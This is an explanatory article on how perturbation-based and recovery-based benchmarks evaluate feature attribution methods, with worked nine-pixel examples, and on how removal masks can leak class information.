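# Perturbation-based and recovery-based benchmarks for feature attribution, and the leakage of information through feature removal

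## Feature attribution and why it is hard to check

Feature attribution methods explain a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input mattered to the output. These parts, called features, are pixels in an image or words and word fragments in a text. Developers use the scores to debug models, and a doctor could use them to see which region of a scan led a model to its diagnosis. There are dozens of methods and they often disagree, so researchers have built benchmarks to test them. Perturbation-based benchmarks remove the features that a method ranks highest and measure how much the prediction worsens. Recovery-based benchmarks add something to the input that is known to change the prediction, restore the top-ranked features from a clean copy, and measure how far the prediction returns to normal.

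### From scores to a mask

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) treats the model as a function F that turns an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) into a number, such as the score of one class. An attribution is a list (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of feature xᵢ to F(x). The paper measures this contribution relative to a baseline, an input that represents the absence of signal, such as a black image.

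A very small classifier makes this concrete. Its images have nine grey pixels in three rows of three, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Every image shows a bright vertical bar in either the left or the right column, and the classifier has to say which. It multiplies the left column's pixels, from top to bottom, by 4, 3 and 2, multiplies each right-hand pixel by −1, ignores the middle column, and adds up the results. A positive total means "left", a negative one "right". Now suppose the bar stands on the left and is faint at the top, with all other pixels black:

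| Left-column pixel | Value | Weight | Value × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| Middle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Bottom | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 6 and the answer is "left", but which pixel mattered most depends on how importance is measured. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) uses a linear score of this kind as its motivating example and takes the size of a pixel's weight as its importance, which ranks the top pixel first. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that in a linear model it also makes sense to count weight times value as a pixel's contribution, which ranks the top pixel last of the three. Both measures are defensible. The weight measures how fast the score would move if the pixel changed a little, and the product measures how much of the present score came from the pixel.

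Benchmarks usually rank the features by score and cut the ranking at some number k, rather than using the scores directly. The result is a mask, which Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, write as a list with a one for each feature in the top k and a zero for the rest. With k = 2, the weights above select the top and middle pixels, and the products select the middle and bottom ones. A mask contains less information than the attribution, since a pixel with by far the highest score and one that barely made the top k both become a 1.

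Sorting features by score also involves choices. Many methods give negative scores to features that count against a class, and a large negative score ranks low by raw value but high by absolute value. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, show that maps of the raw and absolute scores highlight visibly different regions. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three scores. Simonyan and colleagues keep the score with the largest magnitude, while Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain*, take the average. A benchmark therefore evaluates a method together with these choices.

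Gevaert and colleagues also distinguish between identifying the features a particular model relied on (model-centric attribution) and identifying the features that are informative about the class regardless of the model (data-centric attribution). The two can differ because a model may ignore most of the informative features or rely on features that are not informative in general. The methods below are model-centric by design.

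### The main groups of methods

Gradient methods differentiate the class score with respect to each pixel, so a pixel ranks high if a tiny change in it would change the score a lot. The gradient of the nine-pixel classifier is its list of weights. In a deep network, the gradient gives a linear approximation of the score that holds only near the given image. Simonyan and colleagues compute this gradient with a single backward pass.

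Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, repairs a defect of the plain gradient. Take a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it is the only thing that could have raised the output. The remedy is to accumulate the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input:

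aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the average gradient between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′).

SmoothGrad is meant to address another complaint, that gradient maps look noisy. It averages the maps computed from many copies of the image, each with random noise added. Smilkov and colleagues saw little further change beyond about 50 copies.

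Class activation maps work at a coarser scale. A convolutional network turns an image into a stack of small grids, each responding to some visual pattern. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM, which weights each grid in the last convolutional layer by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values. On the VGG network they tested, this produces a map of 14 by 14 cells, which is then stretched to the size of the image. A Grad-CAM mask therefore tends to consist of smooth patches, while a gradient mask can be a scatter of single pixels.

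Removal-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version for images, in which a patch counts as important if covering it changes the classifier's output. LIME and SHAP are two popular related methods. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) describes LIME as approximating the model's behaviour around one input with a simple interpretable model, and Shapley methods such as SHAP as estimating what a feature adds across many combinations of the other features. Perturbation-based benchmarks grade these methods using much the same operation that the methods use to compute their scores, which should give the methods an advantage on those benchmarks.

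### The missing ground truth

Ideally, we would check an attribution against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of which features caused the prediction. The weights of the nine-pixel classifier provide this. Anyone with access to a trained network with millions of parameters can compute its outputs and gradients, but nobody can tell directly from the parameters which pixels it used.

Attribution methods often disagree, so comparing their outputs does not show which explanation is correct. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

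Attribution methods can disagree even when the function is known completely, so disagreement alone does not show that most of them are wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which the output is the smaller of two numbers, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the first number, because it is always the smaller one along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley calculation changes one number at a time, in both possible orders. The output rises only when the second change is made, so each number gets the credit in one order and receives one half on average. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey go further, arguing that asking which of two differing explanations is correct is usually ill-posed, because each rests on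 different assumptions.

Attributions are hard to check because nobody knows what the model does, and even with full knowledge there is no single agreed way to divide the credit. More insight into networks would remove only the first obstacle. Some attributions can still be judged without agreement on how to divide the credit. If the function does not depend on a feature at all, that feature should score zero; Sundararajan and colleagues list this among their axioms. In the nine-pixel example, a method that ranked the middle column first would be wrong on any reasonable account. Planting a cause is attractive because a benchmark that could make a model's prediction depend only on a known set of features would have something definite to check against.

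### Faithfulness and plausibility

Researchers long judged attribution maps by eye because they had no ground truth to compare them against, a reason Smilkov and colleagues state explicitly. They inspected a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than those of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. They also concede that the network might really depend on scattered pixels. If so, the noise SmoothGrad removes describes the network correctly, and removing it makes the map less accurate.

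In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. They argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because people who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Sun adds a third property, utility, which is whether the explanation helps users reach their goal.

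An explanation's usefulness doesn't show that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would misrepresent what the model had used.

Human annotations have the same problem. In the pointing game, one of the tests that Selvaraju and colleagues apply to Grad-CAM, a map scores a hit if its highest point falls on the object that people have marked in the image. This is a fair test of whether a method can locate objects, but using it to test faithfulness assumes that the model relies on the same parts of the image as people do. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example in which Integrated Gradients highlights the leaf as well as the cabbage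 butterfly in a picture. The leaf may well have contributed to the prediction, but a box drawn around the butterfly would count the leaf's pixels as errors.

An odd-looking map therefore has at least two possible causes. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a picture of a bird, for which the model's logic may be sound or flawed and the explanation may be faithful or unfaithful. Visual inspection cannot tell these cases apart, and an unfaithful explanation can produce a sensible map that hides a flawed model. Sundararajan and colleagues had met the same problem. Every experiment they could think of mixed up errors from the altered data, the model and the attribution method, so they turned to axioms instead. Gevaert and colleagues note that methods satisfying these axioms can still be inaccurate, and that several methods can satisfy the same axioms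 while giving different scores. Faithfulness therefore still has to be measured, despite the difficulties. Jacovi and Goldberg add that it should be measured by degree, since any explanation simplifies and a search for counterexamples will always find one.

### Two tests on one image

A classifier has been trained to answer "ship" whenever a small white square appears in an image, so it answers "ship" for a photograph of a dog with that square in one corner. Researchers call such a planted pattern a trigger. An attribution method scores the pixels for the answer "ship", and the benchmark makes a mask from the highest-scoring pixels, using as many as the square contains. A good method should produce a mask that covers the square.

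The perturbation-based test paints the masked pixels grey and runs the classifier again. If the score for "ship" drops sharply, the method passes. The recovery-based test, the idea behind Yang and colleagues' BackX benchmark, replaces the masked pixels with those from the original photograph, which has no square. If the classifier goes back to "dog", the method passes.

Greying and restoration can give different results when the attribution method is wrong. Suppose the method's mask covers the dog's head. Greying the head produces a kind of picture that was not in the classifier's training data, and the score for "ship" may fall for that reason alone. Sundararajan and colleagues raised this objection to removal in 2017. Restoring the head changes nothing, because the head is the same in both photographs, so the answer stays "ship" and the method fails the test. Restoration therefore gives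 a clearer verdict, but it needs a planted cause and an untouched original, whereas greying works on any model and any image.

Rong and colleagues raise a second worry about removal, that the outline of the removed pixels can itself reveal the class. They measure this leaked information in bits.

### Information in bits

The nine-pixel images serve again, this time with a bar that is always fully white and stands on either side equally often. Let C be the side. The entropy of C measures how uncertain it is before anyone looks:

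H(C) = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

With two equally likely sides, the entropy is 1 bit, the information in the answer to a fair yes-or-no question. If the bar were on the left nine times in ten, the entropy would be only 0.47 bits, because guessing left would usually be right.

Now let X be the middle pixel of the left column. The conditional entropy H(C|X) is the uncertainty about C that remains, on average, after seeing X. Mutual information is the reduction:

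I(X;C) = H(C) − H(C|X)

A white pixel means left and a black one means right, so no uncertainty remains and I(X;C) = 1 bit. The centre pixel is always black, so its mutual information with the side is 0. If the left-hand pixel were faulty and showed the wrong value one time in four, H(C|X) would be 0.81 bits and the mutual information only 0.19 bits.

Conditional mutual information asks what X tells about C to someone who already knows a third quantity, Z:

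I(X;C|Z) = H(C|Z) − H(C|X,Z)

Let X be the intact left-hand pixel and Z its counterpart in the right column. Z alone determines the side, so X adds no information once Z is known, and I(X;C|Z) = 0, although I(X;C) = 1. Conditioning can also increase information. Suppose two pixels, X and Z, are independently black or white at random, and the class C is whether they match. Neither pixel alone gives any information about the class, so I(X;C) = 0, but the two together determine it, so I(X;C|Z) = 1. Because conditioning on Z can either reduce or increase the information X gives about C, we cannot assume a direction when Z is the mask.

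These quantities describe the data and what an ideal reader could learn from them, not any particular model. A classifier that gave the right-hand pixel a weight of zero would never use it, even though the pixel would still carry the full bit.

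## How perturbation-based benchmarks work

Perturbation-based benchmarks differ in the order in which they remove features, in the fill (the values that replace the removed features), and in whether researchers retrain the model before measuring. Each choice can change which attribution method scores best.

### Pixel flipping and the area over the curve

Bach and colleagues began in 2015 with black-and-white images, where removing a pixel means flipping it to the other colour. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended this pixel flipping to colour photographs. They divide an image x into small regions, rank the regions by attribution as r₁, r₂, and so on, and remove them one at a time:

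x⁽⁰⁾ = x, x⁽ᵏ⁾ = g(x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾, rₖ)

Here g is an operation that destroys the information in one region, for example by overwriting it with random values. After each step they run the classifier again and record its score f for the class it originally predicted. This order of removal is called most relevant first, or MoRF. If the attribution is good, the score falls steeply in the first few steps. Samek and colleagues summarise the curve by the area over it:

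AOPC = 1/(L+1) × Σₖ [f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾)], with k running from 0 to L

L is the number of steps, and the final figure is the average over all images. A larger AOPC is better.

The nine-pixel classifier from the previous section illustrates the calculation. Its input image has a bar on the left that is faint at the top, and the classifier's score for "left" is 6. Two attributions rank the pixels, one by weight times value and the other by weight alone. Removing a pixel means painting it black.

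| Step | Removed (weight × value) | Score | Drop | Removed (weight) | Score | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 6 | 0 | none | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | middle | 3 | 3 | top | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | bottom | 1 | 5 | middle | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | top | 0 | 6 | bottom | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | a black pixel | 0 | 6 | a black pixel | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | a black pixel | 0 | 6 | a black pixel | 0 | 6 |

The drops add up to 26 for the first ranking and 23 for the second. Dividing by 6 gives AOPCs of 4.33 and 3.83, so weight times value scores higher. Both measures of importance are still defensible, though, because painting a pixel black removes exactly its weight times its value, so the test has that definition of importance built in.

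No order could beat 4.33 here, because the ranking sorts the pixels by how much damage removing each one does. In a deep network, the damage from removing one region depends on which regions have already been removed, and a hundred regions can be ordered in far more ways than anyone could try. The best possible AOPC is therefore usually unknown, so a score means little unless it is compared with the scores of other methods or of a random order, which Samek and colleagues use as their reference.

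Researchers also remove the least relevant features first (LeRF). This tests whether the features at the bottom of a ranking are dispensable, while MoRF mainly tests the top. Under LeRF, a good attribution should leave the score almost unchanged for as long as possible. In the example, both rankings start with the six black pixels, and the score stays at 6. At the seventh step, ranking by weight times value removes the top pixel and the score falls to 5, while ranking by weight alone removes the bottom pixel and the score falls to 4.

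Samek and colleagues replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, reasoning that a region matters if replacing it in arbitrary ways lowers the score. They replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7% of its area, and repeated each run ten times to average out the randomness. Two configurations with 5,040 images each took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

The score can depend heavily on things other than the attribution. Samek and colleagues found that, with the same classifier, gradient maps scored below random order on photographs from SUN397 but clearly above it, at least in the early steps, on photographs from MIT Places. Their explanation was that the classifier had been trained on MIT Places, so the SUN397 photographs were unfamiliar to it even before any pixels were removed. They also found that AOPC rose and fell with a network's accuracy as it trained. An AOPC from one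 model and data set therefore can't be compared with an AOPC from another.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, gave the procedure the form that most image researchers now use. Their deletion metric removes pixels in MoRF order, plots the probability of the predicted class, and takes the area under the curve, so a lower score is better. This area gives the same information as AOPC. In the table above, the six scores in the left-hand ranking average 1.67, which is the starting score of 6 minus the AOPC of 4.33. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) leaves the untouched image out of the average, which would give 0.8 here. This does not change the order of two methods on the same image.

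The insertion metric instead starts from an image with no visible content, adds the original pixels in order of importance, and measures how quickly the class probability rises. Higher scores are better.

Petsiuk and colleagues used different fills for insertion and deletion. They started insertion from a heavily blurred copy of the image because revealing pixels on a plain canvas creates sharp edges that can form misleading shapes. If the revealed region happens to be oval, for example, the classifier may predict a balloon. For deletion, they overwrote pixels with a constant value because a good classifier can infer the content of a small blurred patch from its surroundings. Both decisions are sensible, but they rest on what made the classifier behave as expected, and blur also gave higher insertion scores for every method.

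Insertion and recovery-based benchmarks both restore original features, but they differ in the rest of the image. In a recovery-based test, the model's input is always a nearly complete image. Insertion puts the features into an otherwise blank or blurred image, so most of the input in the early steps is fill.

That affects the score, so *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion, which starts at the original image and stays near it for a while. It also observes that deletion favours maps that sharply pick out a small region, because removing that region lowers the score fast. Insertion favours more spread-out maps, because scattered secondary evidence helps the classifier recognise something in an otherwise empty image. The paper uses this to explain why RISE, the attribution method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced along with the metrics, does well on insertion, while the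 paper's own method leads on deletion.

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) measured how far each altered image lay from its nearest training image in the network's internal representation. About 80% of the insertion score came from images far outside the training distribution, and about 80% of the deletion score came from images still close to it. Insertion ranked methods much the same whatever the fill, which would normally count in its favour. Picard and colleagues think the rankings agree because every run begins with an unnatural image, and the methods that score best are those that bring the image close to the training distribution in the fewest steps.

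### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

In text, the corresponding tests come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven language data sets in which people have marked the evidence for each answer. The explanation under test is a rationale, a set of words or sentences that supposedly led the model m to its prediction. If x is the full text, r the rationale and j the predicted class, then

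comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x without r)ⱼ

A large value means the model became much less confident without the rationale. Sufficiency measures the effect of keeping only the rationale. It is usually calculated as the model's confidence on the full text minus its confidence on the rationale alone, and a small difference is good.

Suppose a classifier is 90% confident that a film review is positive, and the rationale is "superb acting". Given only those two words, the model is 85% confident, a drop of just 5 points, so the rationale is sufficient. But the review also calls the film a delight, and with "superb acting" removed, the model is still 80% confident. The comprehensiveness score is this 10-point drop, which is poor because the rationale left out evidence that the model could use just as well.

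These measures closely resemble the image metrics. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows formally that AOPC, like comprehensiveness, measures the drop from the original score, and averages that drop along the ranking. An attribution that scores every word can therefore be tested at a single cut-off, which turns it into a mask, or at many. Unlike image regions, words can be removed without putting anything in their place, but the remaining fragments may still be unlike anything in the training data. DeYoung and colleagues offer their metrics as a starting point.

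### Distribution shift and ROAR

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how much unfamiliar inputs can distort a removal test. They took ResNet-50, a common image classifier, trained on more than a million ImageNet photographs, and replaced a random 90% of the pixels in each test image with the average colour. Accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%.

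Most of the information needed for classification had therefore survived. The original network lost 76 percentage points of accuracy, and a network trained on the altered images recovered about 63 of them. These figures support the concern about the greyed dog's head, known as the distribution-shift objection. The original model's output alone does not show whether a drop comes from lost evidence or from the strangeness of the altered image.

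Hooker and colleagues' answer is ROAR, short for remove and retrain:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training set and the test set.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new model from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the pixels, and train several models at each level, since training runs differ slightly by chance.

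Lower accuracy in the retrained models indicates a better attribution. These models have learned from images with grey patches, so the patches are no longer outside their training distribution. Hooker and colleagues argue that a fill value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. They also tested keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the others (keep and retrain), but all methods scored within a narrow range, so this test did little to distinguish them.

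ROAR requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues tested 18 variants of attribution on three data sets, which required 540 altered data sets, including those for keep and retrain. They trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700. Researchers with less computing power have to train fewer. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) retrained three times for each of eight methods at five levels, and used the small images of CIFAR-10 because that many runs on ImageNet were not feasible. The method has nevertheless spread. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) lists more than a dozen studies that apply or build on it, but also reports a persistent bias connected with the blurriness of maps.

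### Is the retrained model still the right one?

ROAR measures a different model from the one whose predictions the attribution explains. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this objection, but argue that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were uninformative or other pixels carry the same information.

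Redundancy of that kind is a serious problem for ROAR. In the nine-pixel images with a fully white bar, a classifier might read only the middle pixel of the left column. A correct attribution then ranks that pixel first and gives all the others zero. ROAR removes the pixel and trains a new classifier, which reaches perfect accuracy by reading another pixel of the bar, so the correct attribution looks worthless. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing at several levels of removal, since accuracy should fall sharply once the last redundant feature is gone. That helps if the attribution ranks all the redundant features highly. A correct attribution doesn't do so here, because the original classifier ignores the other pixels. Their order is therefore arbitrary, and the sharp fall comes no sooner than it would by chance.

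*GANMEX* (2020) distinguishes AOPC, which measures a particular model, from ROAR, which measures a series of retrained models and gives more information about which features matter in the data set. In the terms of Gevaert and colleagues, retraining moves the test from model-centric towards data-centric attribution.

The experiment that Hooker and colleagues use to justify retraining illustrates this. They generated data with 16 features and a hidden number z whose sign is the label. Only four features contain z, but all 16 contain varying amounts of a shared noise source, η. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 that don't contain z. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if those features had mattered. With retraining, it held steady until 75% of the features were gone and the informative ones began to be removed. Hooker and colleagues conclude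 that the test without retraining had wrongly given a bad ranking a good score.

But those 12 features were useful to the original model. Although they carry no information about z by themselves, they reveal η, which a model can subtract from the four informative features to estimate z more accurately. The linear model in the experiment, fitted by least squares, gives them weight for this purpose. (The two matching pixels in the previous section were a similar case.) Overwriting the 12 features stops the noise from cancelling, and the predictions fail. The test without retraining therefore correctly showed that the model relied on these features, while ROAR correctly showed that a new model could manage without them. I would not call either result an error, but the first is more relevant for explaining an existing model.

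Retraining also lets the new model learn from an additional source of evidence, the positions of the missing pixels, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) pointed out.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, ran a ROAR-style test both with and without retraining. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares the two ends of a ranking:

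DiffROAR(k) = accuracy with only the top k% of pixels − accuracy with only the bottom k% of pixels

A random ranking scores zero on average, and a negative score means that the bottom-ranked pixels were more useful than the top-ranked ones. Shah and colleagues tested plain gradients on ordinary networks and on adversarially trained ones, which learn from images altered to fool them. With retraining, the gradients of ordinary ResNets scored below zero whenever fewer than about 40% of the pixels remained, while those of adversarially trained networks scored well above zero. The gradients of ordinary multilayer perceptrons, a simpler kind of network, scored above zero on one data set and near zero on another.

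Without retraining, the results for the ResNets were the same, but the ordinary perceptrons now passed along with the adversarially trained ones. Shah and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to distribution shift, especially at small k, where most of the image is missing, and therefore prefer to retrain. Another possible explanation, which the comparison cannot rule out, is that the perceptrons relied on pixels that a retrained network could do without. Shah and colleagues say the main limitation of both ROAR and DiffROAR is the assumption that retrained models learn the same features as the original.

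They therefore built a data set in which they knew where the evidence was. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order: a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and a meaningless pattern. Their networks reached 99.99% accuracy and gave the same answer on almost every image when the pattern was blank, so they evidently used the digit. But the gradients of ordinary networks also highlighted the pattern. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients highlighted only the digit, which suggests that the gradients had been marking places where a digit appears in other images. This experiment involves no retraining and supports the DiffROAR finding about gradients, but it does not show that retrained models are reliable stand-ins in general.

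### How the fill changes the result

Retraining has one clear benefit. Shah and colleagues replaced their black fill with random noise on CIFAR-10 and got the same DiffROAR results. Without retraining, the fill can decide which attribution wins, even for the nine-pixel classifier. Overwriting a pixel with the value c lowers the score by weight × (value − c):

| Pixel | Drop with black (c = 0) | Drop with grey (c = 0.5) | Drop with white (c = 1) |
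|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| Middle left | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Each right-hand pixel | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For the same model and image, the best order for removing pixels depends on the colour that replaces them. With black, the best order starts with the middle and bottom of the bar. With grey, removing the faint top pixel raises the score, because grey is brighter than the pixel was. With white, the two bright pixels cannot change, and the best pixels to remove are the black ones on the right.

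Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, which attribution methods achieve the best deletion score depends on how pixels are removed. If removed pixels are set to zero, the optimal methods include gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and RISE. If random noise is added to the pixels instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad are optimal, because the model's output changes by the weight times the noise, regardless of the pixel's original value.

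Deep networks show the same instability. Picard and colleagues scored more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50 with 11 fills, including constant colours, noise, shuffled pixels and versions that preserve part of the image's frequency content. The deletion ranking changed markedly from one fill to another, so a researcher could look for a fill that favoured a particular method.

One proposal is that a good fill should remove information while keeping the image within the model's training distribution. Removal is measured by how far the model's raw class scores shrink as the fill covers more of the image. None of the existing fills did well on both criteria, and those that removed more information tended to produce images further from the training distribution.

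Filling the gap with realistic content does not solve this. Picard and colleagues use the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A correct attribution ranks the snow first, so the benchmark removes it. An image generator then fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the scene is snowy. The classifier still predicts "husky", so the correct attribution fails the test.

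Their own fill depends on the model but not on the image. They search for a picture that brings every activation in the network's second-to-last layer as close to zero as possible, so that the final layer receives no useful information. To keep the picture from becoming noise, they fix the strength of each spatial frequency at its average over the data set and adjust only the phases, which determine where edges and shapes fall. Pixels from this picture then replace the removed ones. In their tests, this fill removed more information than existing fills while staying closer to the training distribution.

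Some of that success follows from the design, since a picture chosen to suppress activations in the second-to-last layer is bound to shrink the class scores. Picard and colleagues also note that the search may not find the best possible picture. A better balance between removal and realism does not show that the resulting ranking of attribution methods is correct, because that would require some independent knowledge of what the model used.

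Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) found in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* that the fill and the order of removal interact. They ranked three attribution methods using two fills: patches from random training images and image content generated by a diffusion model. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

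| Fill | Order of removal | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-image patches | MoRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient |
| Training-image patches | LeRF | LRP | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | MoRF | LRP | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | LeRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient |

Integrated Gradients ranks first or last depending on the set-up, and changing both the fill and the removal order restores the original ranking. Blücher and colleagues explain this pattern with a score for how far a fill takes images outside the model's scope. Set-ups with similar scores produce similar rankings, and MoRF and LeRF become informative at opposite ends of the scale. The shape of the removed patches and how the model was trained also matter, so naming the fill does not fully describe a benchmark.

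Their remedy, the symmetric relevance gain, uses the gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves. A fill that harms every prediction lowers both curves, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of this shared effect. The remaining gap depends more on whether the attribution separated important features from unimportant ones. Blücher and colleagues report consistent rankings across 40 combinations of fill, patch shape and model. Picard and colleagues tested the measure with more attribution methods and a wider choice of fills, and found that the rankings were not entirely consistent.

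## How the pattern of removed features reveals the class

A model retrained on altered images can identify the class from the positions of the missing pixels alone. In the nine-pixel images, a good attribution ranks the bar's three pixels first, and painting them grey leaves a grey column where the bar was. A classifier trained on such images can learn that a grey column on the left means "left", and so reach perfect accuracy without ever seeing a bar. Under ROAR, where a good attribution should make accuracy fall, this attribution gets the worst possible score.

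Rong and colleagues use the term "class information leakage" for information about the class that reaches the test result through the shape of the mask rather than through the values of the remaining features. They derive an equation that separates the two routes.

### Four terms in one result

Let C be the class, M the mask, and x′ the filled image, which has fill values in place of the top-ranked pixels. How well a retrained classifier can perform depends on I(x′;C), the information that the filled image contains about the class. Rong and colleagues call I(x′;C) the evaluation outcome. When the most relevant features are removed first, a low outcome counts in favor of the attribution.

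The derivation starts from a quantity called multi-information, which measures how much knowing the mask changes the information that the filled image gives about the class:

I(C;x′;M) = I(C;x′|M) − I(C;x′)

Swapping the image and the mask gives the same number:

I(C;x′;M) = I(C;M|x′) − I(C;M)

To see why, imagine someone who learns both the mask and the filled image. The total information gained about the class is the same whichever comes first, so

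I(C;M) + I(C;x′|M) = I(C;x′) + I(C;M|x′)

and moving one term across on each side shows that the two expansions are equal. Solving for the outcome gives the identity:

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′)

The first term on the right is the feature information, which the filled image adds about the class once the mask is known. Rong and colleagues regard it as the quantity that a benchmark should estimate. The second term is the mask information, which the mask reveals about the class by itself. The third term is the information that the mask still adds about the class once the filled image is known. Rong and colleagues call it the mitigator because it offsets the mask information.

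Leakage occurs when the mask information exceeds the mitigator. The outcome then exceeds the feature information, so the remaining features seem to contain more evidence than they do.

The identity holds for any three random quantities, so it can't show by itself that a particular benchmark leaks. Whether it does depends on the sizes of the last two terms, which vary with the attribution method, the data and the fill.

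### When the fill gives the mask away

If the fill is a value that never occurs in an untouched image, anyone can recover the mask by marking every pixel that has this value. Rong and colleagues call such a fill an invertible imputation, because one can recover both the mask and the remaining pixels from the filled image.

In that case nothing about the mask is uncertain once the image is known, so H(M|x′) = 0. The mitigator cannot be negative, and it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the mask:

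0 ≤ I(C;M|x′) ≤ H(M|x′) = 0

The mitigator is therefore zero, and the identity becomes

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M)

All the mask information now contributes to the outcome. Filling the removed pixels with a constant grey comes close to this case, because few pixels in natural images have exactly that value, and patches of them are even rarer.

### The left-or-right example in numbers

Rong and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier that must tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. The nine-pixel images with a fully white bar are an example. Suppose three hypothetical attribution methods each mask one of the two outer columns. The first always finds the bar, the second finds it 90% of the time, and the third finds it half the time, which is no better than guessing.

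The mask that always finds the bar reveals the side completely, so its mask information is 1 bit. The mask that is right nine times in ten leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, so it contains 0.531 bits. The guessing mask contains none. The feature information equals the uncertainty that remains after seeing the mask, because the image and the mask together always determine the side. Either the white bar is visible, or the mask must be covering it and so shows which side it is on.

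With a grey fill, the mask is visible in the image and the mitigator is zero:

| How often the mask finds the bar | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Half the time | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 bit |

The outcome is 1 bit in every row. For all three methods, a retrained classifier can answer with the side of the white bar if there is one, and otherwise with the side of the grey column. This rule is always 100% accurate, so the test cannot distinguish a perfect attribution from a coin toss.

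Painting the masked column black hides the mask completely, because the background is also black. The bar is still visible if the mask missed it. If the mask covered the bar, the whole image is black and the classifier can only guess.

| How often the mask finds the bar | Feature information | Mask information | Mitigator | Outcome | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
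| 90% of the time | 0.469 | 0.531 | 0.9 | 0.1 bits | 55% |
| Half the time | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 75% |

The ranking is now correct. The mitigator equals the share of images that are completely black, because only for those images would knowing the mask still reveal the class.

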